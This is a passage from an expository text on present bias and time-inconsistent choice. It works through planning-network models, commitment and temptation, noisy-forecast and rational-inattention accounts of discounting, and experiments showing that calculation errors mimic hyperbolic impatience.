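These examples differ in their details, which makes it hard to work out how much harm present bias can do at worst. *Time-Inconsistent Planning* (Kleinberg and Oren, 2014) makes this easier by representing a project as a network. Each node is a stage of progress, each arrow is a step with a cost, and no sequence of steps leads back to an earlier stage. At each node, a naive agent counts the cost of the next step in full and multiplies the cost of every later step by β. She takes the first step of the route with the lowest resulting total, then recalculates at the next node.

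In their first example there are three routes to the goal, and β = 1/2. The second and third routes share their first step.

| Route | Cost of each step | Total as judged at the start | True total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 16, 2, 2 | 18 | 20 |
| B | 8, 8, 8 | 16 | 24 |
| C | 8, 2, 16 | 17 | 26 |

The naif sets out on route B. After the first step, the rest of B looks like 8 + 4 = 12 and the rest of C looks like 2 + 8 = 10, so she switches to C and ends up with a total of 26, the highest of any route. A sophisticate would foresee this switch but still take the same path. She is as impatient as the naif, and from the start C looks better to her than A, at 17 against 18.

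An inequality in Kleinberg and Oren's proof limits how much a naive agent can lose. Let d be the true cost of the lowest-cost route from where she stands. That route looks to her to cost at most d, because she only ever discounts costs. So if she takes a step that costs c, to a node from which the lowest-cost route costs d′, then c + βd′ ≤ d. This means d′ is at most d/β, so one step can multiply the lowest remaining cost by at most 1/β. Applying the inequality at each of m steps shows that her total cost is at most (1/β)^(m−1) times the lowest possible total. With β = 1/2, the limit is twice the lowest total for two steps and 512 times for ten.

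Procrastination can bring her very close to this limit. Suppose that finishing now takes 1 unit of effort, that waiting takes none, and that each wait multiplies the effort of finishing by 1.9. With β = 1/2, finishing after one more wait always seems to take 0.95 times the effort of finishing now, so she keeps waiting. After ten waits, finishing takes about 613 times the effort it would have taken at the start. The report example has the same structure, since each film is worth less than twice the one before. Kleinberg and Oren call this network a fan. They prove that any large network in which the loss is exponential in the number of nodes must contain a large fan, possibly with groups of nodes in place of single nodes, so losses on that scale always involve repeated chances to put something off.

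Kleinberg and colleagues found a much lower limit for the sophisticate, whose total effort is never more than 1/β times the minimum, however large the network. A pessimist, who thinks her bias is worse than it is, expends at most 1/β̂ times the minimum. An optimist's total effort, like a complete naif's, can exceed the minimum by a factor that grows exponentially with the size of the network.

Although the limit on the sophisticate's cost is lower, she can still pay more than the naif. Suppose, again with β = 1/2, that one route starts with a step costing 100, after which the agent can either pay 1 to finish or take a free step and then pay 1.9. The alternative is a free step followed by one costing 201.8. The naif expects to finish by paying 1, so the first route seems to cost 100.5 and the alternative 100.9. She takes the first route, but puts off the last payment and spends 101.9 in total.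 The sophisticate foresees that she would put it off, so the first route seems to cost her 100.95. She takes the alternative and pays almost twice as much as the naif.

A larger reward can also make the sophisticate turn down a project she would otherwise accept. Suppose the first step costs 3, after which she can either finish directly for 3 or take a free step and then pay 5. With β = 1/2, she counts the cost of the current step double. If the reward is 9, she would refuse the last payment of 5, because it would count as 10. She would therefore have to finish directly, which counts as 6 + 3 = 9 at the start, and she accepts. If the reward is 10, she would make the last payment, so she knows she would take the detour to delay the cost. The project now counts as 6 + 5 = 11 at the start, and she turns it down. If the reward is 11, she accepts again.

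When the network contains only rewards, the naif can instead do better than the sophisticate, as in the coupon example. The naif always collects at least β times the largest possible total, while the sophisticate may collect an exponentially small fraction of that total.

Removing part of the network can help a naif. Kleinberg and Oren describe a student with three weeks to complete two projects. A week takes 1 unit of effort with no project, 4 with one and 9 with two. Passing the course is worth 16, but she counts future effort and rewards at half their value. In week one, she plans to do one project in each of the remaining weeks. In week two, leaving both until week three seems to take slightly less effort, at 5.5 against 6. In week three, doing both would take 9, which is more than the 8 she assigns to passing, so she drops the course. If the instructor makes the first project due at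 the end of week two, she finishes. A sophisticated student would finish without the deadline, because she would know in week two that leaving both projects meant dropping out.

An instructor can also help by dividing up the work. In *Chunking Tasks for Present-Biased Agents*, Halpern and Saraf (2023) calculate the best way to split a step on the least-effort route into two parts. With β = 1/2, the agent counts the current step double relative to later ones, and the first part should be a third of the work. A nine-hour step would look like 18 hours if left whole. If it is split into three hours and then six, the remaining work looks like 12 hours at each stage. *Structural Approach to Guiding a Present-Biased Agent* (2026) studies a planner who alters the network so that the agent completes a chosen set of tasks on the way to the goal.

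### Why an agent might want fewer options

The student would not have asked for a deadline, because in week one she fully expected to do the work. A naif sees no reason to give anything up for commitment, since she thinks her future selves will do what she wants anyway. A sophisticate can have a reason, as the coupon example shows. She takes a film worth 3 because she cannot trust herself to wait for the best one. Binding herself to see the best film would be worth 6.5 to her in week one, so she would give up as much as 3.5 to do it.

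Dean summarises the theory for sophisticated agents as an equivalence between non-exponential discounting, preference reversals and a demand for commitment, but the equivalence can fail in individual problems. In the report-writing example, the sophisticate wants in week one to write the report in week two, and she will, so she gains nothing by committing. In the saving example she does want to commit, but fixing the plan of 50, 25 and 25 is worth only about 3 of her 100. Someone who declines commitment may therefore be naive, time-consistent, or sophisticated with little or nothing to gain from it.

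O'Donoghue and Rabin call the use of commitment devices a "smoking gun" for time-inconsistent preferences. They add that a person's choices can reveal such preferences even when no device is available. Suppose a sophisticate with β = 1/2 can act once in three periods, for immediate rewards of 0, 5 and 1 and delayed costs of 1, 8 and 0. She acts in the first period, for no reward and a cost of 1, though acting in the third would bring a reward of 1 at no cost. She acts early to stop herself from acting in the second period, when the immediate reward of 5 would tempt her to accept the delayed cost of 8. A time-consistent person might also choose this way, but only if she miscalculated.

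The case for treating commitment as proof is weaker than it looks, because preferences need not change for a person to want it. Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer showed this in *Temptation and Self-Control* (2001). Their agent first chooses a menu and later chooses an item from it. Each item x has an ordinary value u(x) and a temptation value v(x), and a menu A is worth

U(A) = max over x in A of [u(x) + v(x)] − max over y in A of v(y).

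She chooses the item with the highest u + v, and the last term subtracts the temptation value, v, of the most tempting item on the menu. If she chooses that item, its temptation value cancels out. If she resists it, self-control lowers her utility by the difference in temptation value between that item and the one she chose.

Suppose a salad has u = 10 and v = 1, and a burger has u = 6 and v = 4. A menu with only the salad is worth 10, and one with only the burger is worth 6. From a menu with both, she picks the salad, because its u + v is 11 and the burger's is 10, but the menu is worth only 11 − 4 = 7. This is 3 less than the salad-only menu because she has to resist the burger, so she would rather go to a restaurant that does not serve it. If the burger's temptation value, v, were 7, she would eat it, and the menu with both would be worth 6, the same as the burger alone.

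Her ranking of menus is complete and stable, and she correctly predicts what she will order. An ordinary consistent agent values a menu by its best item, so removing other items can never make it better. Gul and Pesendorfer's agent also cares about what she has to turn down. They therefore replace the ordinary rule with set betweenness, which requires that if one menu is at least as good as another, the two combined are no better than the first and no worse than the second. In the example, 7 lies between 10 and 6.

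Gul and Pesendorfer's agent would also pay to remove a burger that she is certain not to eat, whereas a sophisticate with changing preferences does not care whether the burger is on the menu if she knows she will order the salad. Evidence that someone wants commitment is therefore not enough to show that her preferences will change. An experimenter would also need to know what she expects to choose without commitment.

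Dual-self models lead to similar conclusions. In Drew Fudenberg and David Levine's (2006) version, which Dean describes, a patient long-run self can restrain a series of short-run selves who care only about the present, but restraint reduces utility. If the reduction is λ times the utility that the short-run self gives up, the model has the same form as Gul and Pesendorfer's. It is also easier to solve than the quasi-hyperbolic game, because the long-run self only has to maximise a sum.

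In Dean's example with logarithmic utility, the person is always tempted to spend everything and saves a fraction δ/(1 + (1−δ)λ) of her wealth each period, where δ is her discount factor and λ measures how hard it is to resist temptation. With δ = 0.95, she saves 95% if resisting takes no effort (λ = 0) and about 90.5% if λ = 1. An exponential discounter who feels no temptation and has a δ of 0.905 would save the same amount as she does when λ = 1. Their behaviour would differ only if someone offered to lock their savings away, since only the tempted person would pay for that.

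## How limited foresight makes a patient agent reverse its choices

*Myopia and Discounting* (Gabaix and Laibson, 2022) describes an agent who cares about every date equally but can't tell precisely what a future reward will be worth to her. On average, she still chooses as a hyperbolic discounter would. Gabaix and Laibson call this as-if discounting, because it looks like discounting but comes from poor forecasts of future value. Hyperbolic and quasi-hyperbolic agents, by contrast, know exactly how much they will enjoy each reward and change their minds because they care less about later ones. The working paper, first circulated in 2017, formalises Böhm-Bawerk and Pigou's suspicion that people neglect the future because they picture it badly.

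### From noisy forecasts to a hyperbola

Suppose she is thinking about a trip to Philadelphia t periods from now, which will be worth u to her. She doesn't know u, so she imagines the trip and forms an impression s = u + ε. The error ε is normally distributed with mean zero, so her impressions are right on average. Gabaix and Laibson assume that more distant events are harder to imagine. In their main case, the variance of ε is σ_ε²t, which is zero for something happening now and grows in proportion to the delay.

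She also knows what such trips are usually like. Their values have a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ_u², since Philadelphia is better in June than in January. This is her prior, or what she would believe without imagining this particular trip. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating a belief on new evidence, makes her estimate

μ + D(t)(s − μ), where D(t) = σ_u²/(σ_u² + σ_ε²t) = 1/(1 + αt)

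and α = σ_ε²/σ_u² is the ratio of the noise variance per period to the prior variance. D(t) is the share of the variation in her impressions that comes from real differences between trips. If the other half of the variation is error, she believes only half of what her impression tells her about how this trip differs from the average one.

Errors cancel out on average, so if μ is zero, her average estimate of a reward worth u is u/(1+αt). A hyperbolic discounter with k = α would value it at the same amount. Yet the patient agent would wait any length of time for a reward she knew to be even slightly better.

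Gabaix and Laibson give three reasons to expect a prior mean near zero. Good and bad events are both common, accepting one pleasant thing often means giving up another, and people may judge a reward against what they expected.

Her estimates are as good as her information allows, and they are right on average across all the trips that give her the same impression. Only someone who already knows that a particular trip will be excellent can see that she undervalues it.

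### A reversal without impatience

Suppose that μ is 0 and α is 0.1, and that she can have an early reward worth 6 or a late one worth 10 that arrives ten periods later. When the early reward is at hand, she can see that it is worth 6. Her average estimate of the late reward is 10/(1+1) = 5, so she takes the early one. If the early reward is t periods away, her average estimates are 6/(1+0.1t) and 10/(2+0.1t). Both equal 4 when t is 5, and she prefers the late reward when t is larger. When t is 20, for example, the estimates are 2 and 2.5.

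When both rewards are far off, the agent foresees them about equally poorly, so the better one tends to look better. As time passes, she can foresee the early reward clearly sooner than the later one.

These are averages, and any one person's impressions can be far off. If the prior has a standard deviation of 10, Gabaix and Laibson's formula implies that 53% of people would choose the late reward from twenty periods away, and 58% would choose the early reward once it was immediately available. The other 42% would have a good enough impression of the late reward, then still ten periods away, to wait for it, although Gabaix and Laibson write that everyone would take the early reward at that point. Some people would therefore switch from the early reward to the late one, and only the net change would look like present bias.

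The same reasoning applies to losses. Gabaix and Laibson describe a driver who spots a pothole in the distance. She would lose 2 by swerving now and 4 by hitting the pothole. Most potholes are small, so her prior has a mean of −1 and a variance of 1, while the noise in her view of this one has a variance of 9. She therefore gives her impression a weight of 1/10, and her average estimate is −1 + (−3)/10 = −1.3. Since a loss of 1.3 seems better than a loss of 2, she drives on and loses 4. Her mistake comes from seeing the pothole poorly, so caring more about the next few seconds would not have prevented it.

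If the prior mean isn't zero, delay can even make a reward look better. The table uses a prior mean of 1, again with α = 0.1.

| True value | Average estimate when immediate | 10 periods away | 30 periods away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.875 |
| −1 | −1 | 0 | 0.5 |

Every estimate moves towards 1 as the delay grows. A mediocre event seems more valuable the further away it is, and a bad one looks pleasant from more than ten periods away. Someone who usually enjoys conferences might agree to a dull one a year ahead and wish she hadn't when it arrives. Ordinary discounting can't produce this change of sign, because −1 multiplied by a positive weight stays negative.

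The standard choice between two rewards would not reveal the difference. If both have the same prior mean, μ cancels out of the comparison, and the agent chooses like a discounter for whom each reward is worth u − μ. The effect of μ shows only when she can also turn both rewards down.

### Why she never pays for commitment

A sophisticated hyperbolic discounter may pay to prevent a reversal that she foresees, but Gabaix and Laibson's agent never does. When she prefers the late reward, she has no reason to expect that she will later value it less. If she had such a reason, she would already have lowered her estimate. If she does change her mind, it will be because she can estimate the rewards more accurately by then.

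Suppose an agent must choose between two rewards. One is certain to be worth 5 to her. The other is equally likely to be worth 0 or 8, so it looks worth 4 now, but she will soon learn its true value. If she has to commit now, she takes the 5. If she can wait, she takes the 8 half the time and the 5 otherwise, which gives her 6.5 on average. Committing now would lower her average by 1.5, so someone would have to pay her to do it.

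Gabaix and Laibson compare the patient agent with limited foresight to a naive hyperbolic discounter. The two differ slightly, because a naif would not mind a free commitment, whereas this agent would refuse one. The difference disappears in Gabaix and Laibson's many-period model, where they assume that the agent acts as if she will learn nothing more.

They suggest that poor foresight may explain why so few people buy commitment for its own sake, and why most experiments find little or no willingness to pay for it. But poor foresight can't fully explain reversals. Three of Ainslie's pigeons used a key to commit themselves, and an agent whose only problem was forecasting would not have used it.

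### Estimating a discount function that isn't there

Suppose that an analyst knows what every reward is really worth and how often the agent chooses each early reward over each late one. He assumes that she also knows what the rewards are worth, that she discounts later ones, and that her choices are somewhat random. He then looks for the discount function that best fits her choices. Gabaix and Laibson prove that only D(t) = 1/(1+αt) fits. The proof requires data on at least two rewards at each date and on lotteries that pay out immediately.

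This is because her probability of choosing the early reward depends on the difference D(t)u(early) − D(t+d)u(late), divided by a measure of how noisy her estimates are, where d is the interval between the rewards. The analyst's formula has the same form, so it fits her choices perfectly. In the example above, he would report a k of 0.1 for someone who does not discount at all.

The fit is perfect only if the amount of randomness can differ from one pair of dates to another. A discounter's choices could be random to any degree, but for Gabaix and Laibson's agent the same noise causes both the discounting and the randomness. The amount of randomness in an agent's choices is therefore evidence about the source of her impatience.

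Experience can also help distinguish limited foresight from true discounting. An agent with limited foresight should look more patient as she becomes familiar with a kind of reward, because her forecasts improve. Experience would not make a true discounter look more patient, although it might lead her to want commitment if her preferences were time-inconsistent. If an agent instead doubts that a reward will arrive, learning more about the person who promised it can either increase or reduce that doubt.

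Gabaix and Laibson cite studies in which people with higher IQ scores discounted less, and in which a person's discounting in one domain only weakly predicted their discounting in another. Both findings fit the model, but people with different IQ scores may also differ in how much they care about the future.

Comparing the same animals across tasks is more telling. Blanchard and Hayden (2015) gave monkeys two computer tasks with the same timing. The monkeys seemed to discount rewards by 10% per second in an abstract choice task, but hardly at all in a foraging task. No single discount function can describe both results. Blanchard and Hayden attribute the difference to the monkeys' trouble understanding the structure of the abstract task. This trouble need not mean that their forecasts get worse with delay.

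### Does the noise grow with delay?

The agent's impressions vary both because rewards differ and because she makes errors. Her as-if discount rate at any delay equals the percentage growth rate of the total variance of her impressions at that delay. If the variance grows by the same amount each period, this percentage falls as the delay lengthens, which gives the hyperbolic discount function. Other patterns of noise lead to other discount functions.

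| Variance of the noise at delay t | As-if discount function | Average choices |
|---|---|---|
| proportional to t | 1/(1+αt) | can reverse while both rewards are still distant |
| zero now, equal at all later dates | 1 now, then a constant β below 1 | reverse only when the early reward becomes immediate |
| σ_u²(1/δ^t − 1) | δ^t | never reverse |

An ordinary way of forecasting satisfies what Gabaix and Laibson call the "heroic" assumptions behind the exponential case. Suppose a person's enjoyment of something fluctuates around zero. Each week, nine-tenths of its current level carries over and a random change is added. Her best forecast for t weeks ahead is 0.9^t times today's enjoyment. On the occasions when enjoyment t weeks later turns out to be u, today's enjoyment averages 0.9^t · u, so her forecast averages 0.81^t · u. Her forecasts get worse with delay, yet she looks like an exponential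 discounter with δ = 0.81, and her average choices do not reverse.

If a shopper can't picture how hungry she will be next week, her current hunger is her best clue, so she will buy more when she is hungry now. Psychologists call this projection bias. In Gabaix and Laibson's model, the agent relies more on her present feelings when the future is harder to imagine, so projection bias and as-if discounting should occur together.

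Gabaix and Laibson also consider an agent who imagines the future piece by piece. If a reward's value is the sum of N parts and she imagines n of them, D(t) is n/N. Suppose there are twelve parts, imagining each one takes as many mental steps as there are periods of delay, and she can manage 24 steps. She imagines every part up to two periods away, half of them at four periods and a sixth at twelve. Beyond two periods, D(t) is the hyperbola 2/t. If each part instead took the same effort at every future date, she would look quasi-hyperbolic with δ = 1. Gabaix and Laibson acknowledge that they have no evidence on how this effort changes with delay.

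Gershman and Bhui (2020), in *Rationally inattentive intertemporal choice*, cite evidence that people imagine distant events with fewer sensory and contextual details, and that they become more patient when asked to imagine spending a future reward. This evidence supports the idea that foresight gets worse with distance. It doesn't show that the variance of the errors grows in proportion to delay, and without that pattern or a similar one, the model doesn't necessarily predict reversals.

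Gabaix and Laibson also assume that the errors about the two rewards are independent, which is harder to believe when both are sums of money. A person comparing $100 in 30 days with $110 in 31 may not know how useful money will be to her next month, but that uncertainty affects both sums in much the same way, so the $110 should still look better. To take $100 today over $110 tomorrow, she would need an α above 0.1 per day, meaning that one day's delay adds noise with a variance of more than a tenth of the prior variance. With money, errors more plausibly arise because people calculate badly, even when they know the amounts and delays exactly.

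### Larger stakes and better forecasts

In Gabaix and Laibson's basic model, the agent can't do anything about the noise. Gershman and Bhui let her reduce it by thinking harder. They use rate-distortion theory, the part of information theory that deals with how accurately one can describe something using a limited amount of information. They assume that the agent devotes more information to larger rewards and less to distant ones. She then discounts hyperbolically with

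k = 1/(c|r|),

where r is the size of the reward and c measures how strongly larger rewards make her think harder. If c is 0.1, k is 1 for a reward of 10 and 0.1 for a reward of 100. From ten periods away, she values the smaller reward at about 9% of its true worth and the larger one at 50%. This is the magnitude effect.

Both the magnitude effect and the hyperbola follow from what Gershman and Bhui assume about effort. If the agent devoted the same amount of information to every reward, her estimates would shrink by the same proportion at every future delay. The more informative prediction is that people should choose less erratically when the stakes are large, because, within limits on the delay, less noise should make their choices more predictable as well as more patient.

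Gershman and Bhui first tested this on data from Ballard and colleagues (2017), who had asked 1,382 people what sum in a month's time would be as good as a given sum now. The immediate sums were between $20 and $2,000. Some participants also had to justify their answers in writing, which Gershman and Bhui interpret as making them think harder. Estimates of k varied less for larger sums. They were also lower and less varied among people who gave justifications than among those who didn't, and both differences between the groups were smaller for larger sums.

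These results all matched the theory's predictions, but each person answered for only one sum, so the variation was between people. If people differ in c, their discount rates become more alike as r grows, according to the formula for k, even if nobody answers at random.

The second data set avoids this problem, because each of 1,284 Mexican students made the same 27 choices. Gershman and Bhui's model, with two free parameters, accounted for these choices better than a quasi-hyperbolic model with four parameters and several hyperbolic models with three to five.

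They then ran their own experiment with 221 people online, who chose between $1 now and a larger sum, averaging about $5, in one to six months. The theory implied that larger stakes would make choices more predictable, but that this effect would be weaker when the later sums varied more. The results agreed. This time, however, the best-fitting model was a hyperbolic one that adjusted separately for the effects of reward size on discounting and on randomness. All the choices in the three data sets were hypothetical.

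The theory has difficulty explaining choices about losses. An agent who underestimates distant events should prefer to postpone a loss, but dread can make people want to get it over with. Gershman and Bhui also note that the magnitude effect reverses for losses, which their model can't explain.

### Looking only a few steps ahead

An agent might instead foresee the near future perfectly and nothing beyond it. *Human irrationality* (2021), a paper on using people's irrational choices to infer what they want, includes such a planner, which counts all rewards within a fixed number of steps equally and ignores later ones.

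Suppose a patient agent can see only four steps ahead, and one path leads to a reward of 100 at step 4 while another leads to 110 at step 5. At the start she sees only the 100, so she heads for it. After one step she can also see the 110, and she switches to it if the paths have not yet split. If they split at the first step, she cannot switch and can only regret her choice.

Present bias would make her switch in the opposite direction. Her discount function is 1 for delays of up to four steps and 0 for longer delays, so the weight of the later reward relative to the earlier one rises from D(5)/D(4) = 0 at the start to D(4)/D(3) = 1 one step later. For a hyperbolic discounter, this ratio falls as the rewards come closer.

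The planner might also assume something about what lies beyond her horizon. *Monetary Policy Analysis when Planning Horizons are Finite* (2018) describes people who plan as chess and go programs do, looking a limited distance ahead and using what they have learned to value the position they reach. If the planner in the example has learned that going on past step 4 is usually worth 105, she heads for the 110 from the start and doesn't change her mind. If she has learned that it is usually worth 90, she still starts towards the 100 and then switches to the 110. She never switches from the 110 to the 100, because once she can see both she takes the larger.

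In *Bounded Foresight Equilibrium in Large Dynamic Economies with Heterogeneous Agents* (2025), agents forecast economic conditions for a fixed number of periods and assume nothing changes after that. A worker who planned her own finances this way might save little for most of her career, then start saving hard once her forecast included the end of her wages, and so seem to have become more patient.

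People sometimes plan only one step ahead. In *A cognitive tutor for helping people overcome present bias*, Lieder, Callaway and colleagues asked participants to choose three-step routes through a network with a hidden gain or loss at each stop. Revealing the amount at a stop cost $1. Participants could gain or lose at most $4 at the first stop but as much as $48 at the last, so the best strategy was to check the possible end points first.

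In the first round, 38% of the participants who practised without help looked only at first stops, and none planned nearly optimally. After thirty rounds, 9% still looked only at first stops, and 26% planned nearly optimally. Among those who received feedback on every click, the share who looked only at first stops fell from 45% to zero, and 51% planned nearly optimally by the end.

Lieder and colleagues describe the short-sighted strategies as present bias. But the participants were playing for a bonus based on their performance, so they had little reason to want the gains from the first stop sooner. Their quick improvement also suggests that they had been planning badly, not that they cared less about the later stops.

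A limited horizon is less likely to matter in the usual experiments with money, because the experimenter tells people about both payments at the start. It matters more when people have to work out the consequences of their actions for themselves.

Poor foresight can therefore make people switch towards either reward. Noise that grows in proportion to delay tends to move them towards the smaller, sooner one, while a limited horizon moves them towards the larger, later one. Present bias can't explain why some of Read and colleagues' participants became more patient over the weeks. Forecasting noise could explain some of these cases, since individual errors can favour either payment. A limited horizon probably doesn't, because participants could see both payments from the first week.

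## How the difficulty of valuing delayed rewards mimics impatience

People in most experiments know exactly how much money they can have and when. They may still not know what they would accept today instead of $50 in a year, because it is hard to combine the amount, the delay and their own degree of patience precisely. Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2025) argue in *Complexity and Time* that mistakes in combining them produce most of the hyperbolic pattern in choices about money. They found nearly the same pattern when people valued money they would receive immediately.

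### Shrinking a payment instead of delaying it

The experiment replaces each month of delay with a step of arithmetic. Instead of valuing "$50 in 12 months", a participant values "$50 shrunk 12 times", where each shrinking leaves 96% of the previous amount and the payment comes immediately. The correct value is $30.64, so anyone who takes $28 instead loses money. The task imitates exponential discounting with a monthly factor of 0.96, but without any delay that could make participants impatient.

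In the manuscript of Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2024), 500 people answered 18 questions about delays and 18 matching questions about shrinking, in random order. Each question was a list of choices between a fixed later payment of about $40 to $52 and an earlier payment that fell by $2 from one row to the next. The row where a person switched showed roughly what the later payment was worth to her. Delays ran from a week to seven years. The choices about delays were hypothetical, while those about shrinking had a chance of being paid out in real money.

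The researchers compared only the answers that people gave in their first task, so that one task could not influence the other. Participants undervalued payments that shrank a few times and overvalued those that shrank many times. Their apparent annual rate of impatience fell by 5.1 percentage points for every extra twelve shrinkings, compared with 5.8 points for every extra year of delay. Fitting the quasi-hyperbolic function to the shrinking choices gave a δ of 0.96, which is correct, and a β of 0.85. This β can only reflect mistakes, although an analyst would normally take it as evidence of present bias.

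People who put a lower value on shrunk payments also tended to put a lower value on delayed ones. After removing differences between questions, the correlation between a person's valuation of a payment shrunk n times and the same payment delayed by n months was 0.34. If everyone had calculated correctly, their answers about shrinking would have been identical and could not have correlated with anything. Enke and colleagues note that 0.34 is about as high as the correlation between people's answers to delay questions and their answers to the same questions several months later.

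The correlation is good evidence that people approach the two tasks in a similar way, but it doesn't show that arithmetic is the source of the similarity. Some people may tend to switch near the middle of any list. Impatience could also still account for part of the pattern in the delay task, though not in the other, because someone who wants her money now doesn't need to multiply anything by 0.96.

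### Doubtful and inconsistent answers

If the hyperbolic pattern comes from mistakes, it should be strongest among people who have trouble choosing. Enke and colleagues tested this with 645 people who made hypothetical choices about money and 500 who chose between vouchers for UberEats, a food delivery service, with a 25% chance of receiving one. After each list of choices, participants stated how certain they were, as a percentage, that the later payment's true value to them lay within the range their choices implied. Subtracting this percentage from 100% gives their cognitive uncertainty, which is their own estimate of the chance that their choices misstate their preferences. Each participant also completed two of the lists twice.

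Participants expressed some doubt about 75% of their decisions about money, and 60% of the repeated decisions were inconsistent. The implied annual impatience fell by a factor of 4.5 between delays of one month and seven years for decisions made with some doubt, and by a factor of 2 for those made without doubt. Participants were more impatient over short delays and more patient over long ones when they had some doubt than when they had none. A difference in a constant discount rate could not explain this pattern.

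Enke and colleagues found that impatience declined a tenth as fast in decisions with neither doubt nor inconsistency as in the rest. They conclude that at least 90% of the decline comes from mistakes. That conclusion is probably too confident, because people who feel sure of their answers may also have different preferences. However, a person's valuations also responded less to delay when she was more doubtful than usual, which stable differences between people can't explain.

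People's doubts are only a rough guide to their errors. An earlier paper from the same project, *Noisy Cognition and Intertemporal Choice* (Enke and Graeber, 2022), found a correlation of only about 0.17 between cognitive uncertainty and how much people's answers varied when a question was repeated. The paper also found that doubtful participants were twice as likely to revise a decision to follow advice from professional economists. This is easier to explain if they suspected a mistake than if they just wanted the money sooner.

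Making the questions harder strengthened the hyperbolic pattern. For 302 more participants, the researchers wrote either the amounts or the dates as sums, so that $40 became "$(4*8/2)+(8*9/2)-12", and allowed 25 seconds for each decision. Average doubt rose from 21.7% to 35.2%, and the share of repeated decisions that were inconsistent rose from 60.4% to 67.2%. Impatience fell by about 8.8 percentage points per year of delay, compared with 6.9 when the descriptions were simple. This shows that difficulty can cause the pattern, though the time limit may have contributed as much as the sums. It doesn't show how much of the pattern is due to difficulty when the descriptions are simple.

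### From insensitivity to a hyperbolic curve

Mistakes in valuing delayed rewards produce a hyperbolic curve only if they make people respond too little to differences in delay. For example, an exponential discounter with a monthly discount factor of 0.96 might perceive any delay as halfway between its true length and 24 months. Mistakes that were equally likely in either direction would not change the average valuation.

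| True delay | Perceived delay | Her value for $100 | Correct value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 12.5 months | $60 | $96 |
| 12 months | 18 months | $48 | $61 |
| 24 months | 24 months | $38 | $38 |
| 48 months | 36 months | $23 | $14 |

She seems extremely impatient over one month and unusually patient over four years. A delay of t months seems to her to last 12 + t/2 months, so she weights money due after that delay by 0.96^(12 + t/2), or about 0.61 × 0.98^t. Money available now keeps its full value because there is no delay to misjudge. Her weights are therefore exactly quasi-hyperbolic, with a β of 0.61 and a monthly δ of 0.98, although she has no present bias and her true δ is 0.96.

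In Enke and Graeber's model, the valuation itself is too insensitive to the delay. A person starts with a rough idea of what a later dollar is worth before considering how long the delay is, then adjusts it too little because her thinking is imprecise. If she starts at 50 cents on the dollar and moves 70% of the way to the correct value, she values $100 in a month at $82 on average and $100 in four years at $25. Her average valuation never falls below $15, however long the delay, so her discount curve flattens out more than a quasi-hyperbolic one.

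This resembles Gabaix and Laibson's account of noisy forecasts, but their account concerns uncertainty about how good the reward will be. A participant in the shrinking task has no future enjoyment to imagine, so that account can't explain her mistakes without reinterpretation. Enke and colleagues found that answers in this task varied more as the number of shrinkings rose, even though the factor was 0.96 for everyone, which suggests that the imprecision grows with the number of steps in the calculation.

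### When the curve implies a reversal

A hyperbolic discount curve does not necessarily mean that a person will abandon her plans. Researchers often measure the curve by asking people to choose between an immediate payment and a later one. In such a choice, the delay until the later payment is the same as the interval between the two payments, so researchers can't tell whether the person misjudges the delay or the interval. The distinction matters when both payments are in the future, because the delay and the interval then differ.

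Suppose the person in the table can have $100 now or $150 in a month. The month seems to her like 12.5 months, so she values the $150 at $90 and takes the $100, although the correct value is $144. Now suppose both payments are delayed by another twelve months.

If she misjudges each delay from today, 12 months seem like 18 and 13 months seem like 18.5. She then values the $100 at about $48 and the $150 at about $70, so she plans to wait for the $150. A year later the $100 is available immediately, and she takes it.

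If she misjudges the interval between the payments, it still seems like 12.5 months. The $150 is again worth only 90% as much to her as the $100, so she plans to take the $100 and later does. Her choice between two dated payments never changes as they approach, yet her curve, measured from today, is the same as that of the person whose choice reverses.

To tell these cases apart, an experimenter can test stationarity by adding the same delay to both payments, which economists call a front-end delay. Misjudging intervals should not affect the result because the interval between the payments stays the same. In the experiments by Enke and colleagues, a front-end delay of four or six months reduced implied annual impatience by 3 to 4 percentage points in both money treatments and the voucher treatment, and the reduction was unrelated to cognitive uncertainty. Enke and colleagues therefore recommend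 this design for measuring present bias over money, and warn against inferring it from the shape of the discount curve.

The results support the warning more clearly than the claim that complexity does not affect front-end delay designs. In the shrinking task, adding the same number of shrinkings to both payments made people look 3.8 points *more* impatient. Describing amounts or dates as sums also eliminated the usual effect of a front-end delay. Mistakes may therefore hide real present bias in this design, though they apparently don't create a false appearance of it.

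### One long wait or two short ones

A person who misjudges intervals can also value the same delayed reward differently depending on whether she discounts it in one step or two. The person in the example perceives six months as 15 and twelve months as 18. If she values $100 in twelve months directly, it is worth $48 to her now. But she would also accept about $54 in six months instead of the $100, and about $29 now instead of the $54.

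Her choices can therefore go in a circle. She prefers $30 now to $55 in six months, and $55 in six months to $100 in twelve, but prefers $100 in twelve months to $30 now. No discount function can produce these choices. She is time-consistent when choosing between any two of the payments, but has no favourite among all three.

Daniel Read's *Is time-discounting hyperbolic or subadditive?* (2001) suggests another explanation for the hyperbolic curve. Discounting is subadditive when people discount less over a whole interval than they do in total over its parts. When every choice includes an immediate payment, a more distant reward always comes with a longer interval. The discount rate may therefore fall because people underreact to the length of the interval, not because they care less about waiting when the wait is far in the future.

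Enke and colleagues asked people to value payments over eight or twelve months, and over each half of that period separately. Splitting the period raised implied annual impatience by 7.6 percentage points when the delays were real and by 9.9 points when the payments shrank instead. Enke and colleagues write that people with no cognitive uncertainty show no such effect, but their estimates support this only for vouchers. For hypothetical money, the estimated effect without any uncertainty is still 3.6 points, too large to attribute to chance.

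### Choosing by similarity

People may also avoid the calculation altogether. Rubinstein (2003), in *"Economics and Psychology"?*, proposed that many people choose between dated payments in three stages:

1. If one payment is both larger and sooner, they take it.
2. If the payments seem similar in amount or in date, but not in both, they ignore the similar feature and decide by the other.
3. If this doesn't settle the matter, they use some other criterion.

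Someone choosing between $100 in 30 days and $110 in 31 days may find the dates similar and the amounts different, so she ignores the dates and chooses the $110. When the choice is between $100 today and $110 tomorrow, the dates no longer seem similar, so she has to decide in some other way and may take the $100. Ignoring similar dates can therefore cause a real change of plan in someone who has no discount function.

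In the autumn of 2002, Rubinstein asked each of 456 students in Israel and the United States one of two hypothetical questions, to show that hyperbolic discounting could fail to explain choices that this procedure explains.

| Sooner payment | Later payment | Chose to wait |
|---|---|---|
| $467.00 on 17 June 2004 | $607.07 on 17 June 2005 | 55% of 222 |
| $467.00 on 16 June 2005 | $467.39 on 17 June 2005 | 46% of 234 |

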